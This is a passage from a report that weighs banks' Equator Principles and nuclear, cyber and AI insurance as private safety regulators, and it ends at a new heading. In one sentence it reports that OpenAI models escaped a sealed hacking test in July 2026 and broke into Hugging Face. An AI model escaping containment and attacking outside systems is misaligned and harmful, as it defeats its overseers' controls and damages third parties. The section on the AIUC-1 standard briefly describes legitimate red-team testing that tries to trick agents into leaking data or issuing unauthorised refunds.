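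None of this shows whether Equator banks reject bad projects. *Sustainable finance?* (Eshet, 2017) examined this more directly by comparing members' and non-members' financing of projects with extreme environmental impact. Members were involved in no fewer of these projects than non-members, and they financed more after adopting the principles than before. Growth in lending might explain some of the increase, especially since adopters tend to be large banks, as *Banking on the equator* (2007) had already found.

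The evidence on conditions around the projects is worse. According to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), the watchdog group checked 37 Equator projects in high-risk industries in 2020. In 24, it couldn't find evidence of a consultation process, a complaints procedure or both. BankTrack campaigns against many of these projects, and a procedure can exist without public evidence of it, but local people would struggle to use a complaints procedure that BankTrack couldn't find.

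Amiram and colleagues again provide the most favourable evidence on harm. Companies borrowing from banks that had newly adopted the Principles scored about 8 points higher on a 100-point rating of their efforts to cut emissions. Such ratings are partly based on commitments, so it's unclear how much less these companies polluted.

### The Dakota Access pipeline

The Dakota Access pipeline carries oil 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois, passing under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's drinking water supply. On July 27, 2016, the tribe sued the US Army Corps of Engineers over its permits. Six days later, 17 banks led by Citi, Mizuho, TD Bank and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ signed a $2.5 billion loan for the pipeline and a connecting line. According to an open letter from campaigners, reported by Common Dreams (2016), more than a dozen of the 17 had signed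 the Equator Principles.

The principles didn't stop the loan because the United States is a Designated Country. Under the version then in force, compliance with US law was enough, so the banks didn't have to apply the IFC standard on the consent of indigenous peoples. ING (2017), a Dutch bank with a $120 million share, said it had screened all the government permits before lending, and that the project had passed a legal review and had an independent consultant's approval. A UN expert on indigenous rights later said the planners had left the tribe out of consultations.

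That autumn thousands of people camped near the route to block construction, and police used water cannons on them in freezing weather. More than 400 groups signed a letter asking the banks to halt payments, which appears in Cultural Survival's *Global call on banks to halt loan to Dakota Access Pipeline*. The banks had little contractual basis for halting payments, since a borrower with its permits in order wasn't obviously in breach. In December the Army refused permission for the river crossing. After taking office in January 2017, President Trump ordered officials to let construction go ahead, and the Army granted permission on February 8.

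ING met the tribe two days later and offered either to keep pressing the company or to sell its share of the loan. The tribe preferred a sale, because lenders had less influence now that work had resumed. ING sold in March but kept some of the risk of non-payment, explaining that a sale let it make its point without breaching the loan contract. DNB of Norway had tried to use its influence as a lender and had started an independent investigation, but it also sold in March. Fortune (2017) quotes DNB's statement that attempts at consultation appeared to have been "inadequate". BNP Paribas sold its $120 million share in April (BNP Paribas, 2017).

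The sales took no money away from the pipeline, because each buyer took over a bank's share of an existing loan. ING and BNP Paribas together held less than a tenth of the loan, and DNB wouldn't disclose the size of its share. On March 24, three days after ING announced its sale, Energy Transfer Equity, the parent company of the pipeline's operator, signed a new $1.5 billion credit agreement. BankTrack found that TD Bank, one of the four lead banks on the pipeline loan, was among those making new commitments. The pipeline was carrying oil by June.

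CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, pressed both the banks and the Equator Principles Association and reported that this had no effect on the route.

Judges had more influence than the lenders on the Dakota Access Pipeline, at least for a while. In June 2017 a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers hadn't properly considered the effects of an oil spill. In March 2020 the court ordered a full environmental review, and in July it ordered the pipeline shut down, though an appeals court blocked the shutdown before it took effect. The banks had relied on US permits as proof of good practice, but the court found that an important one was unlawful.

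In May 2017, ten Equator Principles banks, six of which had lent to the Dakota Access pipeline, rightly called for closer scrutiny of projects in rich countries and more power to deal with breaches. In their letter, made public in BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* (2017), they also complained that critics had blamed them for being unable to intervene with the pipeline's sponsors. None of the pipeline's four lead banks signed the letter.

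The fourth version of the principles gave them part of this. When a project affects indigenous peoples' traditional land or critical cultural heritage, or forces them to move, an independent consultant must now compare the consultation with the IFC standard, even in the United States. If it's unclear whether the people affected have consented, the bank decides whether this is a "justified deviation". A similar pipeline would get a more thorough report today, but the banks could still fund it.

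### The exit of the large US banks

In March 2024, Citi, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the Equator Principles. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that they left after changes to the group's governance and signatory rules. Politics probably contributed too, since legal threats were breaking up the banks' climate alliances around the same time. All four told Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) that the principles would continue to inform their work.

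The departing banks may well have meant it when they said they would still be "informed by" the Equator Principles. But that is a much weaker commitment than promising not to lend when a client breaks them, and outsiders can no longer expect the annual reports that would show the difference in practice. The banks faced no penalty for leaving. Covenants in their existing loans stayed in force because those are contracts with borrowers, but the banks no longer had to include such covenants in new loans.

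Membership fell from 138 at the end of 2022 to 126 in 2026. Nordea, the Nordic bank, left in April 2026, and it too said it would keep applying such criteria. The signatories dissolved their formal association in 2024 and carry on as a looser group. The group is still active. Equator Principles (2026) announced that Sweden's export credit agency had joined in September, and in June the group published guidance for data centre projects, which AI companies need in large numbers.

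### When the borrower can go elsewhere

The discount that Amiram and colleagues estimated, 45 basis points, gives a rough idea of how much more a borrower would pay if it left the Equator banks. On their average loan of $302 million, that is about $1.4 million a year, or $4.7 million over the average term of 41 months. A borrower will accept audits and annual reports to save that much, but it won't spend $50 million on moving a pipeline if another lender doesn't require it to.

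Many lenders don't impose environmental conditions on borrowers. Cojoianu and colleagues cite research showing that only 17 of 65 infrastructure financiers in China's Belt and Road programme require borrowers to mitigate damage to biodiversity. They also cite a study that found banks in countries with strong divestment commitments and strict environmental policies increased their financing of oil and gas companies abroad.

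Secrecy makes it easier for a company that one bank has turned down to try another. Equator banks share environmental information only with other lenders on the same deal, usually with the client's permission, so there is no public record of why a bank refused a client. By contrast, when Google distrusts a certificate authority, the evidence is on a public website, where Apple can read it the same day. The Equator group's antitrust policy also rules out any collective boycott, and under it banks should assume that any client can comply given "sufficient willingness and time".

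No central body rules on individual loans. Each full signatory must have an independent review at least every three years, but the review only checks the bank's procedures against a sample of deals. People harmed by a project can complain to the company that runs it. BankTrack and other groups have asked for a central complaints body since 2019, but the banks' association dropped the idea after considering it.

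In 2008 Brazil's government took a similar approach, requiring banks to check farmers' environmental compliance before lending to them in the Amazon. The rule applied to all official rural credit there, so a farmer couldn't avoid it by changing banks. Cojoianu and colleagues cite a study finding that it reduced deforestation. No one has shown a comparable effect for the Equator Principles.

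## Insurers as safety regulators in nuclear power and cybersecurity

An insurer has a more direct interest in safety than a bank does, because it pays for the damage when a client has an accident. In the US nuclear industry, insurers send engineers to inspect plants and charge more for badly run ones. Cyber insurers, which cover companies against hacking, spent most of two decades asking clients to fill in questionnaires. Much of the difference comes from the law, which gave nuclear insurers clients who had to buy insurance and couldn't get it elsewhere.

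### How insurance can reduce harm or increase it

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $500 million of damage to its neighbours, and its owner would have to pay. Spending $2 million a year on safety would halve that chance and cut the owner's expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the spending is worthwhile. Now suppose the owner buys full insurance for a flat $10 million a year. The safety spending no longer saves the owner anything, so the owner stops paying for it. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

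An insurer that can check for the precaution could charge careful owners $5 million instead. But this only restores an incentive that the insurance took away. Insurance makes the plant safer than it would be uninsured only if the owner's incentive was too weak to begin with. An owner with only $100 million to lose, for example, wouldn't spend $2 million on safety to save $1 million a year in expected losses. If the law made that owner buy full cover at a price that depended on its precautions, the same spending would save it $5 million in premiums.

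In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, calls this kind of improvement a net regulatory effect. Insurers can adjust the price, turn away risky clients, or refuse cover until a client takes particular precautions. They can also inspect the client during the policy, make the client pay the first part of any loss, and reject a claim if the client broke the terms. Some also pay for research. US car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

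These tools can work. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when monitored.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, US power companies were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance against a disaster. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and set up a way to pay victims. Operators must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell, according to American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells it. At first the government promised to cover some losses beyond that, but Congress later made the operators responsible for them.

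The money for victims of an accident at a large reactor now comes in layers:

1. Insurance for the site pays the first $500 million.
2. The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next part, up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts these first two layers at $15.5 billion together.
3. If that isn't enough, operators can owe a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
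4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million for an accident at somebody else's plant. The American Nuclear Society notes that it could pay in annual instalments, but every operator still has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. The second layer doesn't reward good conduct, though, because operators owe the same amount per reactor however careful they are, and they owe nothing until after an accident.

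ANI provides the first layer. It is an association of US insurance companies, founded in 1956, that share the risk among themselves and with foreign pools. ANI's average premium for 2025 is about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator. ANI employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that score badly. Its scores tend to agree with the NRC's reports on the same plants, so they probably reflect real differences between plants.

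ANI has good reason to look closely at each site because, at $1.5 million for $500 million of cover, it loses money on average if the chance of an accident that uses up the full amount is above 0.3% per year. The operator has much less reason to care about the premium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs for 8,000 hours a year and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $320 million, so even a doubled premium would be less than 1% of its revenue. ANI's leverage comes instead from being the only seller of cover that the law requires.

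Insurers also seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put the figure at once in 20,000 years, and the later accident rate was much closer to the insurers' figure. This is weaker evidence of insurers' judgment than it appears, because an insurer without competitors can charge more than it expects to pay out, which would make an estimate based on its premiums too high.

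### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant's liability insurance, from the nuclear insurance pools, hadn't prevented the accident, but it worked well as compensation. Adjusters gave families who had left the area money for living expenses, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total for claims and legal costs at about $71 million.

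The industry's response probably did more for safety. Power companies realised that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. INPO inspects and grades plants and recommends improvements. It relies mostly on peer pressure, because chief executives don't want to have the worst plant in the country.

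Operators also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It covers damage to the plants themselves, while ANI covers harm to the public. NEIL gave INPO's inspections more force, in a chain that begins with the government:

1. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure the cost of cleaning up their own sites. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.
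2. NEIL is currently the only insurer that provides this cover.
3. NEIL sells only to members of INPO.
4. INPO's inspections affect the terms and premiums that NEIL offers.

An operator that left INPO would therefore lose insurance that it needs to satisfy the NRC. NEIL's members also have money at stake in one another's plants. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if its funds run short, though it never has. A member paying $5 million a year could owe another $50 million because of a different member's carelessness.

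Companies that depend on one another's reputations are not always more open as a result. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

### How much credit the insurers deserve

Trout writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The fall is real, but it's hard to say how much of it insurance caused.

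The NRC could account for much of it. It licenses every plant, sends its own inspectors and can take a licence away. According to its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the NRC inspects a plant more heavily as the plant's performance declines, and the worst performers must commission an outside review of their safety culture. The NRC (2026) put 90 of the 95 operating reactors in its top category for 2025. INPO has needed this government power too. It once forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the NRC.

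Mutual liability doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. Congress made operators responsible for one another's accidents in 1975, but they founded neither INPO nor NEIL until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four years is a short time to judge by, however. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for INPO to the recognition that one company's actions affect all the others, and that would have been true without any insurance.

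Trout concedes that ANI's record before 1979 is a mild point against insurers, but takes it as evidence that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside shareholders. That may be right, but it is hard to test because NEIL, INPO and tougher regulation all arrived within a few years of one another, and no group of US plants went without them. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which is a fair description. The insurers' most distinctive contribution was probably to make INPO membership unavoidable and tie premiums to its grades.

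### The promise of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen. The victims could now sue, and companies bought insurance to cover the lawsuits. By October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurance would also improve security, and it brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers. They could also update their requirements every year, while regulators took years to write a rule.

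The US cyber insurance market has grown to $16.6 billion a year, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026). But insurers mostly haven't offered the expected discounts for good security. Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, attribute this to several problems.

Insurers had poor data, because companies didn't have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The data also went out of date. Hackers, unlike fires, constantly look for ways around the defenses against them, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

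Inspection was weak too. A company might truthfully answer on a questionnaire that it requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

Cyber insurers could have tested clients' systems properly, but competition discouraged it. If a thorough test cost $30,000, it would take up 2% of the average premium for a nuclear site but 60% of a $50,000 cyber premium. A client who found the test intrusive could also buy from a rival that only required a form. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients pushed insurers to keep assessments light. And if an insurer paid to find out which defences worked,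 its competitors could benefit from the findings without paying.

The most troubling problem is that a liability insurer can save money without preventing any harm. After a cyberattack, insurers often supply lawyers to run the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes keep the findings out of written reports in case the victims' lawyers obtain them. The client may then never learn how the hackers got in, and the insurer loses evidence it needs to price the next policy.

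### After the ransomware losses

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers. The pandemic can't explain the 2019 claims, though it probably made 2020 and 2021 worse.

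Insurers then became stricter. Trout says that they now scan clients' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and largely agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. This is closer to what the government had hoped for in 2012, but it does not yet show that the new requirements reduced attacks on clients. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, however, says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify clients' precautions.

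Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers' losses on cyber policies came to only 32.4% of premiums, partly because much of the NotPetya damage was claimed under other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance. An insurer can stay profitable by charging enough and excluding the worst disasters, even if its clients keep getting hacked.

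### Trout's conditions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a two-step test. The first step is to check whether companies would take too little care without insurance, as they might if they couldn't pay for the full harm, expected a government bailout or were racing their competitors. Trout thinks insurance is most useful against rare disasters that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers who fear for their own safety can already punish the company by not buying a dangerous product.

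The second step asks whether insurers will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. This depends on the kind of client, risk, insurer and market:

| Trout's condition | Nuclear power | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little care without insurance** | Likely, since a disaster could cost more than an operator owns and harm the whole industry | Partly, since companies bear much of the cost of an attack but not all of it |
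| **Clients large enough to be worth inspecting** | Yes, a few dozen sites | Some, among many small companies |
| **Risk that insurers can track, with clear liability** | Mostly, since the technology changes slowly and the law says who pays | No, since attackers adapt and companies dispute who is at fault |
| **Specialist or mutual insurer** | Both | Mostly general insurers |
| **Concentrated market that clients can't avoid** | Yes, by law | No |

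Nuclear power does well on every condition in the table and cyber insurance on hardly any, which fits their records. This is weak evidence for the framework, however, because Trout used both industries to build it. The industries also differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which conditions matter most. ANI met nearly all of the conditions before 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident still happened that year.

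Pollution insurance provides some separate evidence that insurers can improve safety. Studies that Trout cites found that it reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Its effect on small, frequent pollution was weak at best, and insurance sometimes seems to have made it worse.

### What this means for AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. Few companies have to report harm from AI, the technology changes quickly, and even developers disagree about how to make it safe. They therefore expect insurers to base premiums on company size and industry, and developers to learn that safety work doesn't make their insurance cheaper. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require reports, audits and tests early instead of waiting for insurers.

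Trout agrees that insurers won't do much good if governments leave the market alone, but disagrees about what a better-designed market could achieve. Trout mainly hopes for a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies, roughly like NEIL. Trout also argues that insurers can learn about AI faster than they learned about reactors, because anyone with access to a model can attack it cheaply to see how it fails. This would help with some risks, but an insurer would still need the developer's permission to test models before release, and staff who could interpret the results.

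Trout also argues that even crude premiums would help, because they rise with the scale of a developer's business and so discourage reckless growth. This seems a weak answer to the race between developers. If two rivals of the same size pay the same premium however they behave, both earn a little less, but cutting corners still gains each of them the same $0.5 billion as in the first payoff table. To change that, the insurer must be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

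Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is more convincing for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI than for frontier developers. There are only a few frontier developers, so an insurer could inspect each one thoroughly, as ANI does with nuclear plants. But frontier developers don't have to buy catastrophe insurance, and the largest can insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so an insurer that demanded intrusive inspections today would probably lose the client.

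Insurers also have little financial reason to prevent harm they would not have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies pay for the harm they do unless the law makes them liable for it. Trout welcomes California's 2025 AI safety law, as do Schwarcz and Wolff. It requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, which should give insurers better information. But the law caps its penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so any larger payment would have to come from an ordinary lawsuit.

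## Insurance for AI companies today

At the end of 2026, most AI insurance is for companies that use the technology, and frontier developers have little cover compared with the claims they face. Insurers are also excluding AI risks from many ordinary business policies. Threatening to withdraw cover would therefore put little pressure on a frontier developer to behave more safely.

### Cover that nobody priced

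Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, but they may still cover losses it causes. This is known as silent cover. Suppose an accountant relies on a chatbot that misreads a tax rule, and a client loses $200,000 and sues. The firm's policy covers negligent advice and doesn't exclude AI, so the insurer probably pays, even though it never asked whether the firm used chatbots and charged nothing for the risk.

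*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Agents are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, for example by placing orders or changing software. Insurers know little about how their clients use them. The organisers of a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, admitted that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect so little data on AI use.

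Silent cover can also fail when a client needs it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their cyber policies define "user". If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage by a rogue AI agent.

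### The new exclusions

Insurers have started to end the ambiguity by excluding AI. Much of the US market uses standard wordings from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published six forms excluding generative AI, which produces things like text and images, in July 2025, and its exclusions for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

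- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

The broadest form of the exclusion applies to any claim "arising out of" generative AI. According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, if a builder used AI for one cost estimate, the exclusion could apply to a later claim on the same job.

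Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to remove cover. AIG obtained permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to press reporting that CSIS cites.

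Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There were none in mid-2025. The count covers filings rather than policies, and one insurer using the same form in 20 states would presumably appear many times. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

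Insurers have understandable reasons for caution. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range makes it hard to estimate the cost of a typical claim. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. But a blanket exclusion doesn't improve safety by itself, because careful clients lose the same cover as careless ones and can't regain it by improving.

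### Policies that cover AI by name

A small group of insurers and start-ups sell what the industry calls affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI. CSIS describes the main products:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Munich Re** | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Client and insurer agree a performance target |
| **Armilla AI** | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
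| **Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)** | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| **Testudo** | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies that use it |
| **AXA XL** | Tampering with training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Munich Re's policy, on sale since 2018, is the easiest to connect with safety. If a lender buys software to screen mortgage applications, for example, the insurer might agree to pay if the software's accuracy drops below 95%. The insurer has to measure that accuracy before it can set a price, and Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. Beazley, a London insurer, asks clients structured questions about how they govern AI, which is cheaper than testing but has the same weakness as the old cyber questionnaires.

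### AIUC-1, from test to policy

AIUC, a San Francisco start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The standard combines checks on a company's procedures with outside testing of the agent.

For an airline's customer service agent, the process would go roughly like this:

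1. Testers try to trick the agent into revealing another passenger's booking, producing abusive messages or inventing a refund policy. They also check whether it can issue refunds that it has no authority to give.
2. An auditor checks the airline's procedures, such as who is responsible for the agent, what records it keeps and how staff would respond to a failure.
3. The airline fixes the problems and receives a certificate. It has to repeat the technical tests regularly to keep it.
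4. The insurer uses the results to decide whether to cover the agent and how much to charge.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and need safeguards to get the insurance. The idea is sensible, though all three stand to benefit from it, since Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout works with it. AIUC's policyholders include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

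AIUC both writes the standard and insures against failures, so claims should show it which tests miss problems. But it also has a reason not to make the tests too hard, because it wants to sign up clients. The scheme is too new for claims to show whether certified agents cause less harm.

AIUC-1 mainly tests a finished product that a business is about to use. The frontier developer of the underlying model may face its most dangerous decisions months earlier, when training the model or letting it run experiments inside the company. A certificate for the airline's agent reveals little about those decisions.

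### Why the customer needs the insurance

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a hospital group pays OpenAI $2 million a year and a faulty answer from the model leads to $40 million in injury claims, the group could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. Anthropic offers comparable terms. Both companies do promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims.

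The hospital therefore needs insurance and has to meet the insurer's conditions. The insurer could require a doctor to check the model's answers, but it couldn't make OpenAI delay an unsafe release.

Insurers could put indirect pressure on developers by charging a hospital more if it used a model with a bad safety record. Three developers supply over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, but a hospital still has some choice. The bigger difficulty is that insurers don't yet have the comparable accident data on each model that they would need.

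### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cover

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, with help from the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is several times what the specialist products offer, but OpenAI faces claims that could total billions of dollars.

Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also highlights the rising cost of insuring the company's directors and officers, and the company's uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum.

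In a blunter warning about future accidents, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but insurers seem to agree with this warning. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models.

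OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked at paying claims themselves. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money and discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also explored captives and considered using investors' money for future settlements.

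A captive can build up reserves, but it makes a poor safety enforcer because its client owns it. A captive that buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, is a partial exception. The reinsurer is an outsider with money at stake, so it could demand inspections before agreeing to share the risk.

### What a refusal would cost

If its insurers withdrew, OpenAI would lose at most $300 million of cover for claims, minus the premiums it would save. In the example at the start of this report, complying with a safety condition cost a developer $500 million. OpenAI would rather lose its insurance than pay that much, even if it were certain that the insurers would withdraw.

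The loss is also small compared with developers' funds. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so $300 million would be about 0.2% of that. A refusal might worry investors if it became public, but insurers don't usually announce which companies they have turned down.

Directors' and officers' insurance might give insurers a little more influence, because it protects the people who make the decisions. Few people would want to join the board of a listed company without it. But these insurers worry mainly about shareholder lawsuits, which may have little to do with public safety. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has also let companies use captives for this cover since 2022.

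Insurance gives much more leverage when a business can't operate without it. In 2012 the US and its European allies cut off access to liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals required that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. AI developers don't depend on any comparable gatekeeper that requires them to be insured.

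US law doesn't generally require frontier developers to insure against harm caused by their models. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes compulsory insurance for certain AI applications. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

**Customers.** Businesses routinely ask suppliers for proof of insurance. These requests matter a lot to a start-up, but customers have less power over OpenAI or Anthropic. CSIS reports that large customers accept liability terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to go without frontier AI. Customers that can't negotiate a higher liability cap probably can't require a developer to carry a $5 billion insurance policy either.

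A bank that finances a data centre will want it insured against fire and storms. This insurance protects the bank's collateral but is unrelated to how the models running there behave.

### AIUC's plan for cover in the billions

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC published in July 2026, sets out what insurers would have to build. Trout is the lead author, and the many co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. The plan has eight parts:

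1. **Incident data:** insurers pool records of accidents and near misses.
2. **Disaster models:** they study events that could hit many clients at once.
3. **Standards:** expert bodies write specific requirements that auditors can check.
4. **Contracts:** insurers agree on definitions and make cover for AI explicit.
5. **Client assessment:** they test clients' systems as well as sending questionnaires.
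6. **Pricing:** premiums depend on test results, safeguards and how much the client uses AI.
7. **Monitoring:** insurers keep checking during the policy, eventually using data from cloud companies and model developers.
8. **Claims:** they investigate what went wrong and use the findings to improve standards and prices.

If the industry cooperates on this, Trout and colleagues think companies could buy affirmative AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030. Limits would have to grow twentyfold in about four years to get from AIUC's $50 million to $1 billion. This is more plausible because a large company can stack policies from several insurers in a "tower", so no single insurer has to risk $1 billion.

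The plan's best idea is to use tests in place of some of the missing claims history, because an insurer can test the current version of an agent. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims data from even two years ago may come from a very different product.

They also cite anaesthesia, where researchers used insurers' claims files to develop safety measures that helped cut deaths sharply. Doing the same for AI will be harder because AI systems, unlike patients' bodies, change with each software release.

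Insurers may also struggle to cooperate because each can benefit from its competitors' research without paying for it, as in cyber insurance. They have overcome this problem before, for example in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. However, Trout and colleagues also want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents.

Even if it succeeds, the plan may put little pressure on frontier developers. It advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses they can't insure because many clients could suffer them at once, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. The airline would be covered if it set up its agent badly, but not if a flaw in the model broke every airline's agent on the same day. An insurer that doesn't pay for losses from such flaws has little reason to care which model its client uses.

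### Whether the retreat slows adoption

CSIS is more worried that exclusions will stop businesses from using AI. It argues that an uninsurable activity is effectively forbidden for many companies, and that in the worst case a lack of cover could halt the AI boom.

There is little evidence so far that a lack of insurance slows companies' use of AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they did so because they feared errors, not because they lacked insurance. Business spending on frontier AI still grew by over 300% in 2025, but this growth came before most insurance exclusions for AI took effect, so it doesn't show how companies will behave without cover.

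CSIS itself reports that large customers accept bad liability terms, which suggests that many would also continue without insurance. Small companies are more likely to hold back, because one lawsuit could ruin them. They may also struggle to replace the coverage they lose. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer offers a product to fill the gap.

CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents, a joint federal and state group on insurance policy wording, and licensed private organisations to verify companies' safety practices. It also proposes a government backstop for the largest losses. Verification would probably do the most for safety, because an insurer without AI experts could make the verifiers' approval a condition of cover.

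## Catastrophic losses too large to insure

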